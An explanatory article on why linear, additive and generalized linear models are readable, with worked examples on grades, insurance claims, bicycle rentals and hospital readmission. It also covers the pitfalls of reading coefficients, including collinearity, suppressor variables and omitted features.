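# How linear and additive structure makes machine learning models readable

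## What does it mean to read a model?

Linear and additive models make predictions by adding up separate parts, usually one for each input. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed number and sums the products. An additive model instead uses a curve for each input and sums the heights of the curves at the input values. Because the parts stay separate, a person can examine them one at a time, which has long been an advantage where someone has to answer for a prediction. According to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), the credit-scoring company FICO has trained models with logistic regression, a linear method for yes-or-no outcomes, and gave interpretability as a reason. However, Lipton's paper is largely a complaint that researchers often call a model interpretable but seldom say what they mean by it.

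A model, in this setting, is a function. It takes the recorded facts about a case, which are its features, and returns a prediction. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, work through about the smallest example there is. Their data describe pupils at Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20, and their model predicts a pupil's grade in mathematics from the same pupil's grade in Portuguese:

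predicted maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

The 12.55 is the average grade in Portuguese. A pupil with a 15 in Portuguese therefore gets a predicted maths grade of about 12.3.

The modeller chose only the form of the model, a straight line. The numbers 10.46 and 0.77 came from training, which searches for the pair with the smallest average loss over a set of examples called the training data. The loss measures how bad a single prediction is. Here it is the squared difference between the predicted grade and the real one, so if the pupil above got a 9, the loss for that pupil is about 11.2.

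A low loss on the training data proves little by itself, since a flexible enough model can nearly memorise its examples. Modellers therefore keep some examples back and measure the loss on these held-out data. On held-out pupils, the straight line has an average squared error of 16.0, a typical miss of about four grade points. A small neural network that Freiesleben and colleagues trained for comparison has an average squared error of 8.9. The network used all the available features and the line used only one, so the gap does not show how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable formula.

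### Three models on paper

Consider an insurer that wants to predict how large a claim will be. *Towards Explainability of Machine Learning Models in Insurance Pricing* (2020) gives a formula with three terms for this:

log(expected claim) = β₀ + β₁ × driver's age + β₂ × vehicle's age + β₃ × (1 if male, 0 if not)

Each β after the first is a coefficient, the fixed number by which the model multiplies a feature. The formula has a logarithm because this model adds its terms on a logarithmic scale. Suppose training sets the four βs to 8.0, −0.01, −0.02 and 0.10. The entire model is then the formula with these four values filled in.

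A second insurer may doubt that claims change with age at a constant rate. It replaces the term for the driver's age with a curve, which might start high for teenagers, fall until the forties and climb again after seventy, and it does the same for the vehicle's age. The result is a generalized additive model, or GAM. It can be drawn as a small set of graphs, and a reader gets a prediction by reading one height off each graph and adding them up.

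A third insurer uses a boosted ensemble of a thousand decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the features (is the driver under 25? is the car more than ten years old?), and each path through it ends in a number. Boosting builds the trees one after another, fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. If a path can contain up to six questions, a tree can have up to 64 end points, and the thousand trees can hold up to 63,000 questions and 64,000 numbers.

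All three models fit in a file, and anyone with the file can compute any prediction exactly, but only the formula and the GAM can be read one part at a time. The effect of the driver's age is a single number in the formula and a single curve in the GAM. In the ensemble, age may appear in several hundred trees, and the effect of a question about age depends on the questions around it, which concern the car or the driver's sex, so a reader can't find the effect of age in any one place in the file.

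Size is only part of what makes the ensemble hard to read. The ensemble is also a sum, but its terms aren't separated by feature. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *4 Methods Overview* points out that limiting every tree to a single question turns the ensemble into something like a GAM. Even a thousand such trees are quite easy to read, because each concerns only one feature, and one can add up all the trees about age, for example, and draw the total as one curve.

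To read a model, a person needs to know how its parts combine as well as what each part computes. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, imagine a reader who knows exactly what a model computes from a patient's age and from the patient's blood pressure. This reader still cannot predict the output, because the model might add the two results, multiply them, or let the effect of one depend on the value of the other. In an additive model, the results from all the parts are added. In a neural network, it is much harder to work out how the parts combine. Freiesleben and colleagues note that a large value of one weight in their grades network could raise the prediction, lower it or make no difference, depending on the rest of the network.

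Access to a model's parameters, the numbers that training fixes, is therefore not the same as understanding the model. The common phrase "black box" tends to obscure this difference. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, use it for both formulas too complicated for any human to understand and formulas that a company keeps secret, such as COMPAS, which courts across the United States use to predict whether a defendant will offend again. Publishing the COMPAS formula would at least let readers see it, but publication wouldn't help them understand the thousand trees, which they can already see.

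### Lipton's three senses of transparency

Lipton distinguishes several meanings of transparency in a model. The strictest is *simulatability*, which means that a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. The three-term claims formula is simulatable. For a 40-year-old man with a five-year-old car, the sum is 8.0 − 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 7.6, and undoing the logarithm gives an expected claim of about 2,000.

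What counts as reasonable time is a matter of judgement, though Lipton thinks the limits of human cognition narrow the disagreement to a few orders of magnitude. A linear model isn't necessarily simulatable, since nobody steps through a formula with thousands of terms. Lipton argues that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a large enough linear model, rule list or decision tree. A tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 end points, but any one prediction takes at most ten answers, so a person may be able to follow every prediction and still have no overview of the tree. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may come in two versions, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction.

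*Decomposability* requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation, but nobody has to hold them all in mind together. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) uses the generalized additive model (GAM) as its example. A doctor can understand a GAM's curve for age without working out a full prediction. Similarly, *4 Methods Overview* declines to call a regression with hundreds of features entirely interpretable, but accepts that one can interpret its coefficients individually.

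The features must also mean something to the reader. A reader can't interpret a coefficient on a column labelled V17 without knowing what the column measures. Lipton argues that this is a practical problem for linear models, because they often need heavily processed features to match the accuracy of neural networks, and each round of processing makes the features harder to recognise.

*Algorithmic transparency* is about the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians know how the loss changes with the parameters and can prove that training will reach a single best solution, even on a dataset nobody has collected yet, provided that no feature duplicates the others. In 2016, Lipton found no such guarantee for deep neural networks. Their training methods worked well, but nobody could prove in advance that they would work on a new problem.

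Later surveys have departed from this last definition. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) counts a model as algorithmically transparent when a user can understand how it gets from an input to an output. Its example is a method that finds the most similar known case and copies its label. This definition concerns the model in use and leaves open how training behaves. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) also nests the three properties, so every simulatable model is decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That is false under Lipton's definitions. A two-term formula on columns labelled V1 and V2 is trivial to compute by hand, but its parts have no intuitive explanation.

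### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

An inherently interpretable model has a form that the modeller restricts before training so that people can understand the trained model, or at least its parts. A post-hoc explanation is a separate account of a model's behaviour that another method computes after training, and it is available even for models that nobody can read. People disagree about whether inherently interpretable models should replace post-hoc explanations in important decisions.

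Rudin and colleagues write the restriction into the training problem itself. Training then minimises

average loss + C × interpretability penalty

within whatever hard limits the modeller has put on the form. The penalty might grow with the number of terms, for instance, and C settles how much extra loss the modeller will accept for a shorter formula. They do not offer one penalty for all purposes, since what makes a model understandable differs from field to field. A handful of features may be ideal in a table of patient records, whereas a classifier of photographs that looked at only a few pixels would strike most people as baffling.

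The border between the two approaches is also less sharp than the definitions suggest. Even logistic regression, a standard example of a readable model, needs some arithmetic after training to turn its coefficients into the odds ratios that medical researchers quote. There is also no agreed test for whether a model is readable. Merry and colleagues complain that the prevailing standard is still "we know it when we see it", which a regulator cannot audit. They propose that a model qualifies if, for every part and every combination of parts, someone can state what it does and give evidence that the statement is true. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for explanation methods, distinguishes what an analyst can inspect from what a recipient can understand, and notes that a readable model's results still need to be communicated, like any other model's.

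### The function, the data and the cause

Suppose someone understands the grades model completely. The coefficient 0.77 is a good place to look for what this person knows.

If the Portuguese grade goes up by one point, the fitted function's predicted maths grade goes up by exactly 0.77. As a description of the statistical pattern among pupils, 0.77 is an estimate. Freiesleben and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91, which is only as good as the assumptions behind it, including that the relationship is a straight line. A headteacher might also want to know whether extra Portuguese lessons would raise maths grades. The coefficient cannot settle that causal question, because other factors, such as having educated parents, might raise both grades.

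By inspecting a model, a reader can directly learn only the function it computes. To learn about the data or the causes, the reader must make a further inference, which can be wrong even if they understand the model correctly.

In 1973, the statistician Francis Anscombe published four datasets of eleven points each that have almost exactly the same best-fitting line, y = 3.00 + 0.500x. One dataset is an ordinary scatter around a line, and another follows a smooth curve. A third lies on a different straight line apart from one stray point, and in the fourth all the points but one share the same x. A person who has only the fitted line cannot tell which of the four datasets it came from.

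With several features, a poor fit can also mislead readers about which features matter. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes an experiment on mortality data in which the outcome should depend only on age and body mass index. As the dependence became less linear, a linear model began to give weight to features unrelated to the outcome. Its coefficients still described the model's function correctly, but they were wrong as a description of the data. The paper argues that boosted trees would be preferable in such a case even if both models were equally accurate on held-out data.

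A feature can matter in the data even if the model's function doesn't use it. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model of five-year mortality on 25,535 people from a health survey. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They deliberately left out BMI, so changing it can't alter a prediction. But BMI is correlated with features the model does use, such as waist circumference, so learning a person's BMI still gives us reason to expect a different prediction for them. Chen and colleagues argue that BMI can be considered relevant or irrelevant, depending on who asks. An applicant who was refused a loan needs to know what the bank's model responds to, while a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares about the biology and very little about the particular model.

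A model can also match the data and still mislead about causes, and testing it on held-out data will not reveal this. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Those patients did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively. Data from more patients at the same hospitals would presumably have shown the same pattern. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide who could wait would have withdrawn the aggressive treatment that lowered these patients' risk.

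*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) concludes from such problems that no trained model, however simple, has an unambiguous interpretation unless one knows the causal structure behind its training data. Part of the argument rests on suppressor variables, which are features that are unrelated to the outcome but receive a coefficient because they cancel noise in another feature. The conclusion seems right for interpretations that make claims about the data or about causes. It does not apply to interpretations of the function itself, because a reader with the formula can still work out how the prediction changes when an input changes. Merry and colleagues accept the corresponding limit on their own test, which is that a model can pass it with a complete and verified explanation and still be wrong about the world.

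## Why does a weighted sum give each coefficient a meaning?

In most models, the effect of changing an input depends on the case at hand. In a linear model it doesn't, and a little algebra shows why. A linear model has the form

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

where x₁ to xₚ are the features of a case, each w is the coefficient of one feature, and b is a constant called the intercept. Suppose that feature xⱼ rises by an amount d while the other features stay where they are. Only one term changes, so everything else cancels when we subtract the old prediction from the new one:

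new prediction − old prediction = wⱼ(xⱼ + d) − wⱼxⱼ = wⱼd

The result doesn't depend on the starting value of xⱼ or on any other feature. One number therefore describes the feature's effect for every case, and a person can quote it on its own, like the 0.77 in the grades model.

If features j and k change by d and e, the prediction changes by wⱼd + wₖe, whichever feature changes first. When all features are zero, the prediction is b, so any other prediction is b plus a contribution wⱼxⱼ from each feature, with no term that depends on two features together.

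It is easy to forget that a coefficient describes how the prediction changes with one feature while the others stay fixed. scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* contrasts a coefficient with the slope of a line through a plot of one feature against the outcome. The other features also vary in the plot, so the slope and the coefficient can differ considerably when features are correlated.

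### What a product term changes

A term that multiplies two features removes these properties. The chapter *GLM, GAM and more* in Molnar's textbook has a model of the number of bicycles that people rent on a given day. Among its terms are

74.5 × temperature + 776.7 × workday − 34.4 × workday × temperature

where workday is 1 on working days and 0 on days off. An extra degree adds 74.5 rentals on a day off but only 74.5 − 34.4 = 40.1 on a working day, presumably because commuters ride in most weathers. A reader who looks at the −34.4 alone might conclude that warmth reduces rentals on working days, which is false.

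The model predicts about 834 more rentals for a working day at 20 degrees than for a day off at 10 degrees. If we raise the temperature first, the warmth adds 745 and the switch to a working day adds 89. If we switch to a working day first, the switch adds 433 and the warmth adds 401. The total is the same either way, but the formula doesn't determine how much of it is due to the working day, so we would have to choose a rule for dividing it.

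Statistical software still treats this as a linear model because the prediction is linear in the columns of the data, and the product is just another column. But the prediction isn't linear in temperature and type of day, the two inputs a reader would want to change.

### Sums on another scale

A weighted sum can take any value, which is awkward when the outcome is a count or a probability. In *GLM, GAM and more*, a linear model of daily coffee drinking, fitted to 200 simulated days, predicts a negative number of cups for some of them. A generalized linear model keeps the weighted sum but equates it with a transformed version of the expected outcome:

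g(expected outcome) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₚxₚ

The transformation g is called the link function. In ordinary linear regression, it leaves the expected outcome unchanged, and in the insurer's claims formula, it is a logarithm. Nelder and Wedderburn (1972), in *Generalized linear models*, showed that one fitting procedure works for a family of such models, including those for counts and yes-or-no outcomes. Their "linking function" goes in the opposite direction, from the sum to a parameter of the outcome's distribution.

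With a logarithmic link, undoing the link turns sums into products, because exp(a + b) = exp(a) × exp(b). The coffee model with a log link has a coefficient of 0.98 for working days, and exp(0.98) is about 2.66, so the model predicts 2.66 times as many cups on a working day as on a day off with the same stress and sleep. This factor is the same from every starting point, so the model predicts 1.66 extra cups for someone who would otherwise drink one and about 5 extra for someone who would otherwise drink three.

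SAS's *Generalized Linear Models* points out that the link function applies to the mean of the outcome, not to the individual outcomes. Two insurance claims of 100 and 10,000 have a mean of 5,050, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 1,000. An insurer that set its prices by the lower figure would charge too little to cover its claims.

### A logistic model of readmission

Logistic regression is the generalized linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, and its link function is the log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 0.8 gives odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4 (UCLA's *How do I interpret odds ratios in logistic regression*). The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They can be any number, positive or negative, so a weighted sum can never produce an impossible value. Exponentiating the log-odds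 gives the odds, and the formula p = odds/(odds + 1) converts the odds to a probability. For example, odds of 1/3 become a probability of 0.25 (*Binary logistic regression*).

Suppose a hospital wants to predict whether a patient will return within a month of discharge, and training produces this model:

log-odds of readmission = −4 + 0.04 × age + 0.9 × diabetes

Diabetes is 1 for patients who have it and 0 for the rest. Four patients are enough to show how the model behaves.

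| Patient | Log-odds | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 50, no diabetes | −2.0 | 0.135 | 0.12 |
| Age 50, diabetes | −1.1 | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| Age 80, no diabetes | −0.8 | 0.449 | 0.31 |
| Age 80, diabetes | 0.1 | 1.105 | 0.52 |

Diabetes adds 0.9 to the log-odds at both age 50 and age 80, so it multiplies the odds by exp(0.9), or about 2.46, at either age. This factor is the odds ratio. But diabetes raises the probability by 13 percentage points at 50 and by more than 21 at 80. The formula has no interaction term between age and diabetes, so this difference comes from converting log-odds to probabilities. The conversion follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest at a probability of 0.5 and nearly flat close to 0 and 1. Its maximum slope is 1/4, so diabetes can never raise anybody's probability by more than 0.9/4, or 22.5 percentage points.

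The model is therefore additive for log-odds but not for probabilities. Going from a 50-year-old without diabetes to an 80-year-old with it raises the probability by about 41 points. Diabetes accounts for 13 of those points if we add it first, and for more than 21 if we add the 30 years first. The product term caused the same problem in the bicycle example, but this formula has no product term. Age and diabetes interact in this model if we measure their effects in probabilities, but not if we measure them in log-odds.

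Odds ratios are also easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. The two are close only when the event is rare. In this model, diabetes multiplies the odds of readmission by 2.46, but it multiplies the predicted probability by 2.1 at age 50 and by 1.7 at age 80. The terms "odds" and "odds ratio" are easy to confuse too. Molnar's chapter *Logistic Regression* states at one point that a one-unit change in a feature multiplies the odds ratio, but the change multiplies the odds. For readers who want effects in terms of probability, the chapter recommends plots of the model's predictions instead of its coefficients.

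Some interpretations of the coefficients also hold for probabilities. The probability always rises with the log-odds, so increasing a feature with a positive coefficient raises the probability for everyone. Trade-offs between features carry over too. In this model, diabetes adds as much to the log-odds as 0.9/0.04 = 22.5 years of age, so a 50-year-old with diabetes has the same predicted probability as a 72.5-year-old without it.

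### Units and importance

The age coefficient of 0.04 is the effect of a single year, so although the diabetes coefficient is more than twenty times as large, diabetes doesn't necessarily matter more. Between the ages of 50 and 80, the log-odds rise by 1.2, which is more than diabetes contributes.

Each coefficient is measured in units of the prediction per unit of the feature. *Interpreting a fitted linear model* describes a model of penguins in which the expected bill length rises by 0.004 millimetres per gram of body mass. If we weigh the penguins in kilograms instead, the coefficient becomes 4 and the predictions stay the same. The bicycle rental model in *GLM, GAM and more* has a coefficient of −1,802.3 for bad weather and one of 0.6 for the number of rentals two days earlier. A difference of 3,000 in that earlier count changes the prediction by about 1,800, so the smallest coefficient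 in the model can change the prediction about as much as the largest weather effect.

The usual remedy is to standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread. Each coefficient then gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in its feature. If the ages at our hospital have a standard deviation of 15 years, the standardised coefficient for age is 0.04 × 15 = 0.6. If a fifth of the patients have diabetes, that feature has a standard deviation of 0.4 and a standardised coefficient of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so age now ranks above diabetes.

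However, the ranking depends on the patients as well as the function. On a geriatric ward where ages have a standard deviation of only 5 years, the same formula would give age a standardised coefficient of 0.2, and diabetes would rank first if it were as common there. Standard deviations are also an awkward unit for yes-or-no features, since a patient's diabetes status can't change by 0.4. Standardised coefficients are useful for finding which features account for most of the variation in predictions across a population, but the original units are better for working out how one patient's prediction would change.

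### Where zero is

Contributions depend on a starting point as well as on a unit. The intercept is the prediction for a case where every input is zero, which may be absurd. The penguin model's intercept is a bill length of 26.9 millimetres for a bird that weighs nothing. The model in *Logistic Regression* predicts whether a penguin is female, and its intercept corresponds to odds of about 4 × 10⁴¹ that a penguin without a bill or flippers is female. These intercepts have no meaning by themselves and only put the line or curve at the right height for the real penguins.

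An intercept can also describe an ordinary case. The cervical cancer model in Molnar's *Example* uses contraceptives, smoking, pregnancies and diagnosed sexually transmitted diseases, all of which can be zero for a real woman. The intercept of −2.91 gives such a woman a predicted probability of about 5%.

For a categorical feature such as the weather, the modeller has to choose which category counts as zero. Dummy coding gives every category except one its own column, with a 1 for cases in that category and a 0 for the rest. The category without a column is the reference category. In the bicycle model this is good weather, so the coefficients of −374.9 for misty weather and −1,802.3 for bad weather are both differences from good weather. To compare misty with bad weather, a reader has to subtract one coefficient from the other, which gives a difference of 1,427.4.

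If the modeller had made bad weather the reference, good weather would have a coefficient of +1,802.3, misty weather would have +1,427.4, and the intercept would fall by 1,802.3. The predictions would stay the same. With a column for each of the three categories, the coefficients would be undetermined, because adding 100 to all three and subtracting 100 from the intercept would not change any prediction.

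This matters when people scan a table for effects close to zero. In the same model, the summer coefficient compares summer with winter, the reference season, at the same temperature, humidity and wind speed. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −186.9 to 665.5, which a hurried reader might take to mean that summer has no clear effect on cycling. But most people who ask about the effect of the season don't have in mind a summer day as cold as a winter one.

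For explaining a single prediction, an average case is often a better starting point than zero. *Explain Individual Predictions* takes a working day in January from another linear model of bicycle rentals. The temperature was 1.6 degrees and contributed +177.6 rentals, which makes it look as if the weather had helped. It did help, compared with a day at 0 degrees. If the average temperature over the year were 15 degrees, the contribution measured from the average would be about −1,480. The general formula is

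f(x) = f(average case) + w₁(x₁ − average of x₁) + … + wₚ(xₚ − average of xₚ)

and it is as exact as the original, because the amounts subtracted from the separate terms have simply moved into the baseline. At the hospital, if the average age is 65 and a fifth of the patients have diabetes, the baseline is −4 + 2.6 + 0.18 = −1.22. A 50-year-old with diabetes then gets −0.6 for age and +0.72 for diabetes, which brings the log-odds to −1.1, as in the table. A patient without diabetes gets a contribution of −0.18 for not having it. That is correct, but some patients will want an explanation of why a disease they don't have appears on their list.

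### Shorter sums

The algebra holds for any number of terms, but a person's patience doesn't. Sparsity, which means that most coefficients are exactly zero, lets a reader ignore most of the features. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed a way to get it during training. The lasso minimises

average squared error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₚ|)

where λ is a number that the modeller sets. It is a case of the general recipe of Rudin and colleagues, with the total size of the coefficients as the penalty. Tibshirani himself wrote it as a cap on that total, which amounts to the same thing.

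This penalty can produce exact zeros instead of lots of small numbers. Suppose a coefficient is zero, and moving it to a tiny value ε would reduce the error by s × ε. The penalty would rise by λ × ε, so if s is smaller than λ, the coefficient stays at zero. An older method, ridge regression, penalises the squares of the coefficients, so the same move raises the penalty by only λ × ε². For a small enough ε, that is less than the reduction in error, so the feature gets a small coefficient.

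When the features are uncorrelated and suitably scaled, the lasso moves the coefficients that training would produce without a penalty towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 0.5, coefficients of 3, 1 and −0.4 become 2.5, 0.5 and 0. Ridge regression would multiply all three by the same factor, and none would become zero. Because the lasso penalises the size of the coefficients, the features it keeps would depend on whether someone weighed the penguins in grams or kilograms, so Tibshirani standardises the features first.

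Tibshirani's main example predicts the level of prostate-specific antigen, a protein in the blood, from eight clinical measures in men about to have their prostates removed. The lasso kept three: the volume of the cancer, the weight of the prostate and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles. A search for the best small subset of features also picked these three. But when he refitted the model to 200 resampled versions of the data, the central 90% of the coefficients included zero for prostate weight, though not for the other two features. The final formula alone does not show that the coefficient for prostate weight is less certain than the others.

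The lasso shrinks the coefficients it keeps, whereas in the prostate data the coefficients kept by subset search tended to be larger than in the full model. A lasso coefficient still gives its feature's exact effect on the lasso's prediction, but it is likely to be too small as an estimate of the pattern in the data. With three or more correlated features, the lasso can even reverse a coefficient's sign.

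For many problems, a model may need thousands of terms to predict well. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026) counts linear models as decomposable. A linear model stays decomposable even with 5,000 terms, because changing feature j by d changes the output by wⱼd no matter how many other features there are.

Lipton pointed out that very large linear models are not simulatable, although *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* holds that linear regression always is. With 5,000 terms at five seconds each, one prediction would take about seven hours by hand. A reader also can't safely keep only the ten largest contributions. If the other 4,990 are each only 0.01 in size, they could cancel almost completely or add up to nearly 50, which on the log-odds scale is enough to move a prediction from 50% to almost 100%.

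Simulatability is a matter of degree between three terms and 5,000, and researchers have tried to measure it. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes an earlier study that measured how far people's estimates of a linear model's output were from the true output. The paper's own survey counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions about what a formula would produce. Such scores depend on more than the number of coefficients. For example, rounding the coefficients to small integers, as many medical scoring systems do, makes a sum with the same number of terms quicker to compute.

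A feature that is zero adds nothing to the weighted sum, so the number of terms behind a prediction depends partly on how many features are zero in that case. A spam filter might have a coefficient for each of 50,000 words, but an email with 80 different words involves only 80 of them. A single prediction can therefore be easy to follow even when the whole model is not, as with a deep decision tree.

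## When does a coefficient mislead its reader?

People usually read a table of coefficients to learn about the patients or pupils behind the data. A coefficient can describe the model's function exactly and still badly mislead readers about those patients or pupils.

### Features that move together

Suppose a hospital measures blood pressure on both arms of every patient and uses the two standardised readings, which have a correlation of 0.95, to predict a later outcome. The coefficient for the left arm estimates how the outcome changes with the left reading while the right one stays fixed. Only the few patients whose two readings differ noticeably provide any information about that.

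Statisticians call this problem collinearity and measure it with the variance inflation factor:

VIF = 1/(1 − R²)

R² is the share of a feature's variance that a linear model can predict from the other features. Here it is 0.95², or about 0.90, so the VIF is about 10. This means the estimated coefficient's variance across samples of patients is about ten times what it would be if the readings were uncorrelated. Its standard error, the square root of that variance, is about 3.2 times as large. The hospital would need about ten times as many patients to reduce the standard error to what it would be with uncorrelated readings.

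Suppose that both true coefficients are 1 and that the standard error would be 0.3 without the correlation. The estimated coefficient for the left arm would then be negative in roughly one sample in 2,000. With the correlation, the standard error is 0.96, and the estimate is negative in about one sample in seven. A reader who sees a negative estimate might conclude that high pressure in the left arm protects patients.

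Testing the model on held-out patients is unlikely to reveal the errors in the two coefficients, because they nearly cancel. When one coefficient is too low, the other is usually too high, so their sum has a standard error of only 0.3. Predictions are therefore reliable for patients whose readings are both high or both low, which is almost everyone. The difference between the coefficients has a standard error of 1.9, but it affects predictions only for the few patients with one high reading and one low one.

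A penalty in training makes the coefficients look tidier but doesn't show how much each arm's reading matters. The coefficient pairs (1, 1) and (2, 0) give almost the same predictions. The lasso penalises them equally, so chance variation in the data can determine whether a reading stays in the model. Ridge regression penalises (2, 0) twice as much, so it favours an even split even if the two arms don't matter equally. Curves in additive models can trade off in a similar way, which statisticians call concurvity.

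### Features that cancel noise

More data will cure collinearity, but they don't help with suppressor variables. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a simple example with two sensors on a person's head. The first picks up a brain signal mixed with noise from the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat:

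x₁ = signal + noise
x₂ = noise

The predictor x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal perfectly. Its coefficients are 1 and −1, so the two sensors look equally important, although the second contains no information about the signal.

The −1 is correct because the second sensor, though useless by itself, helps us work out the signal once we know the first sensor's reading. If x₁ is 5 and x₂ is 2, the signal is 3. If x₁ is still 5 but x₂ is 3, the signal must be 2.

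A suppressor can even have the largest coefficient in the model. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two groups of brain recordings differ on average in the first channel but not in the second, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. This weighting matters little in a device that only decodes a paralysed patient's intentions, but a surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

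Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, describe a medical case. A blood marker reveals a disease, but its normal level differs between the sexes, while the disease is equally common in both. Suppose that the marker averages 50 in healthy women and 60 in healthy men, and that the disease adds 20. A good model is then

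score = marker − 50 − 10 × (1 if male, 0 if not)

A clinician who sees the −10 could easily conclude that men are at lower risk, when the model is only correcting for their higher baseline.

Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to multiply the coefficients by the covariance matrix of the features, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If the signal and the noise are independent and each has a variance of 1, then x₁ has a variance of 2, x₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The multiplication gives

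x₁: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1
x₂: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

The result, (1, 0), is the activation pattern. Each entry is the covariance between a feature and the model's output, so it shows how strongly the feature reflects whatever the model has extracted. (The full formula also divides by the variance of the output, which is 1 here.)

The pattern can't replace the coefficients, because it doesn't show how the model combines features to make predictions. Using (1, 0) to make predictions would leave all the noise in. A feature the model doesn't use can also have a non-zero pattern, as BMI would in the mortality model that left it out. For ordinary least-squares regression, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each feature with the outcome, which one could compute without training a model.

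It is less clear how often suppressors get large coefficients in practice. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) took recordings from 38 electrodes in a resting epilepsy patient's brain, added an artificial signal to some of them, and trained linear classifiers to detect it. Electrodes without the signal rarely ranked among the ten with the largest weights, especially when the signal was strong and present in many electrodes. But they report that in real recordings of this kind, typically only 2 to 20% of electrodes respond to a given condition. They also concede that it is hard to know which simulated case a real dataset resembles.

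### Explanation methods on the same data

A separate explanation method may not expose the suppressor. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for the results of many such methods on a problem with one informative feature and one suppressor. In one of their settings, the best linear classifier has a coefficient of about 0.70 for the informative feature and −0.71 for the suppressor.

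Several popular methods more or less return these coefficients. Partial dependence, the average prediction at each value of a feature, is a straight line with the coefficient as its slope. LIME, which fits a small linear model around a single case, recovers the coefficients up to a common factor. SHAP divides a prediction among the features, and if it treats them as independent, it gives each one its coefficient times its value. A version of SHAP that allows for correlations also gives the suppressor credit, but a different amount.

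Permutation importance shuffles a feature's values among the cases and measures how much worse the predictions become. In the example with two sensors, shuffling x₂ makes the model subtract the wrong person's noise, and the average squared error rises from 0 to 2. The method correctly shows that the model depends on x₂ for its accuracy. The methods that gave the suppressor exactly zero, including the activation pattern, all use the correlations in the training data.

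Wilming, Budding and colleagues measured the same problem on artificial 64-pixel images. They put a signal in the two left corners and a distracting pattern in the two upper corners, so the upper right corner contained no information about the class. They trained linear classifiers on 100 datasets at each of several signal strengths and checked whether about 15 explanation methods ranked the signal pixels above the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even with a strong signal, LIME and permutation importance scored only about 0.6, while the activation pattern scored close to 1. But the scoring counts a pixel as important only if it is statistically associated with the class, so a method scores lower when it correctly reports that the classifier uses a pixel without that association.

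*Explainable AI needs formalization* turns this standard into a formal requirement, the statistical association property. A method has this property if every feature it marks as important is associated with the outcome. According to the paper, the property is necessary for most uses of explanations but not sufficient. The paper recommends that researchers establish what users need to know and define a correct answer before they design a method.

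Researchers have since extended the activation pattern beyond linear models. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to additive models, whose curves can also give suppressors false importance. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) starts from a linear approximation of a complex model around one case, then computes how each feature varies with the approximation's output among similar cases in the training data. On artificial images, this method mostly beat other explanation methods. But when the shapes could move and rotate and the noise was correlated, it did no better than simple edge detectors, and sometimes worse. It also needs enough training data near each case.

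### Features left out

A coefficient also depends on which other features are in the model. Suppose that the full linear model has coefficients w₁ and w₂, and someone drops x₂ and trains again. The new coefficient of x₁ is

w₁ + w₂ × δ

where δ is the slope of a line that predicts x₂ from x₁. The remaining feature takes over part of the effect of the missing one.

In 1951, the statistician Edward Simpson made up a small example that shows how much this can matter.

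| Deaths | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 3 of 7 (43%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |
| Women | 3 of 5 (60%) | 15 of 27 (56%) |
| Everyone | 6 of 12 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

A linear model that predicts death from treatment alone gives treatment a coefficient of 0. If we add sex to the model, the coefficients are −0.044 for treatment and 0.171 for being a woman. The first model hid the treatment's benefit because the treatment went mostly to women, who were more likely to die. Women make up 67.5% of the treated patients and 41.7% of the untreated ones, so the difference in proportions is 0.258, and −0.044 + 0.171 × 0.258 ≈ 0.

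For someone who doesn't know a patient's sex, 0 is the correct difference between the predictions. If the two groups differ only in sex, though, 0 is the wrong number for deciding whether to treat.

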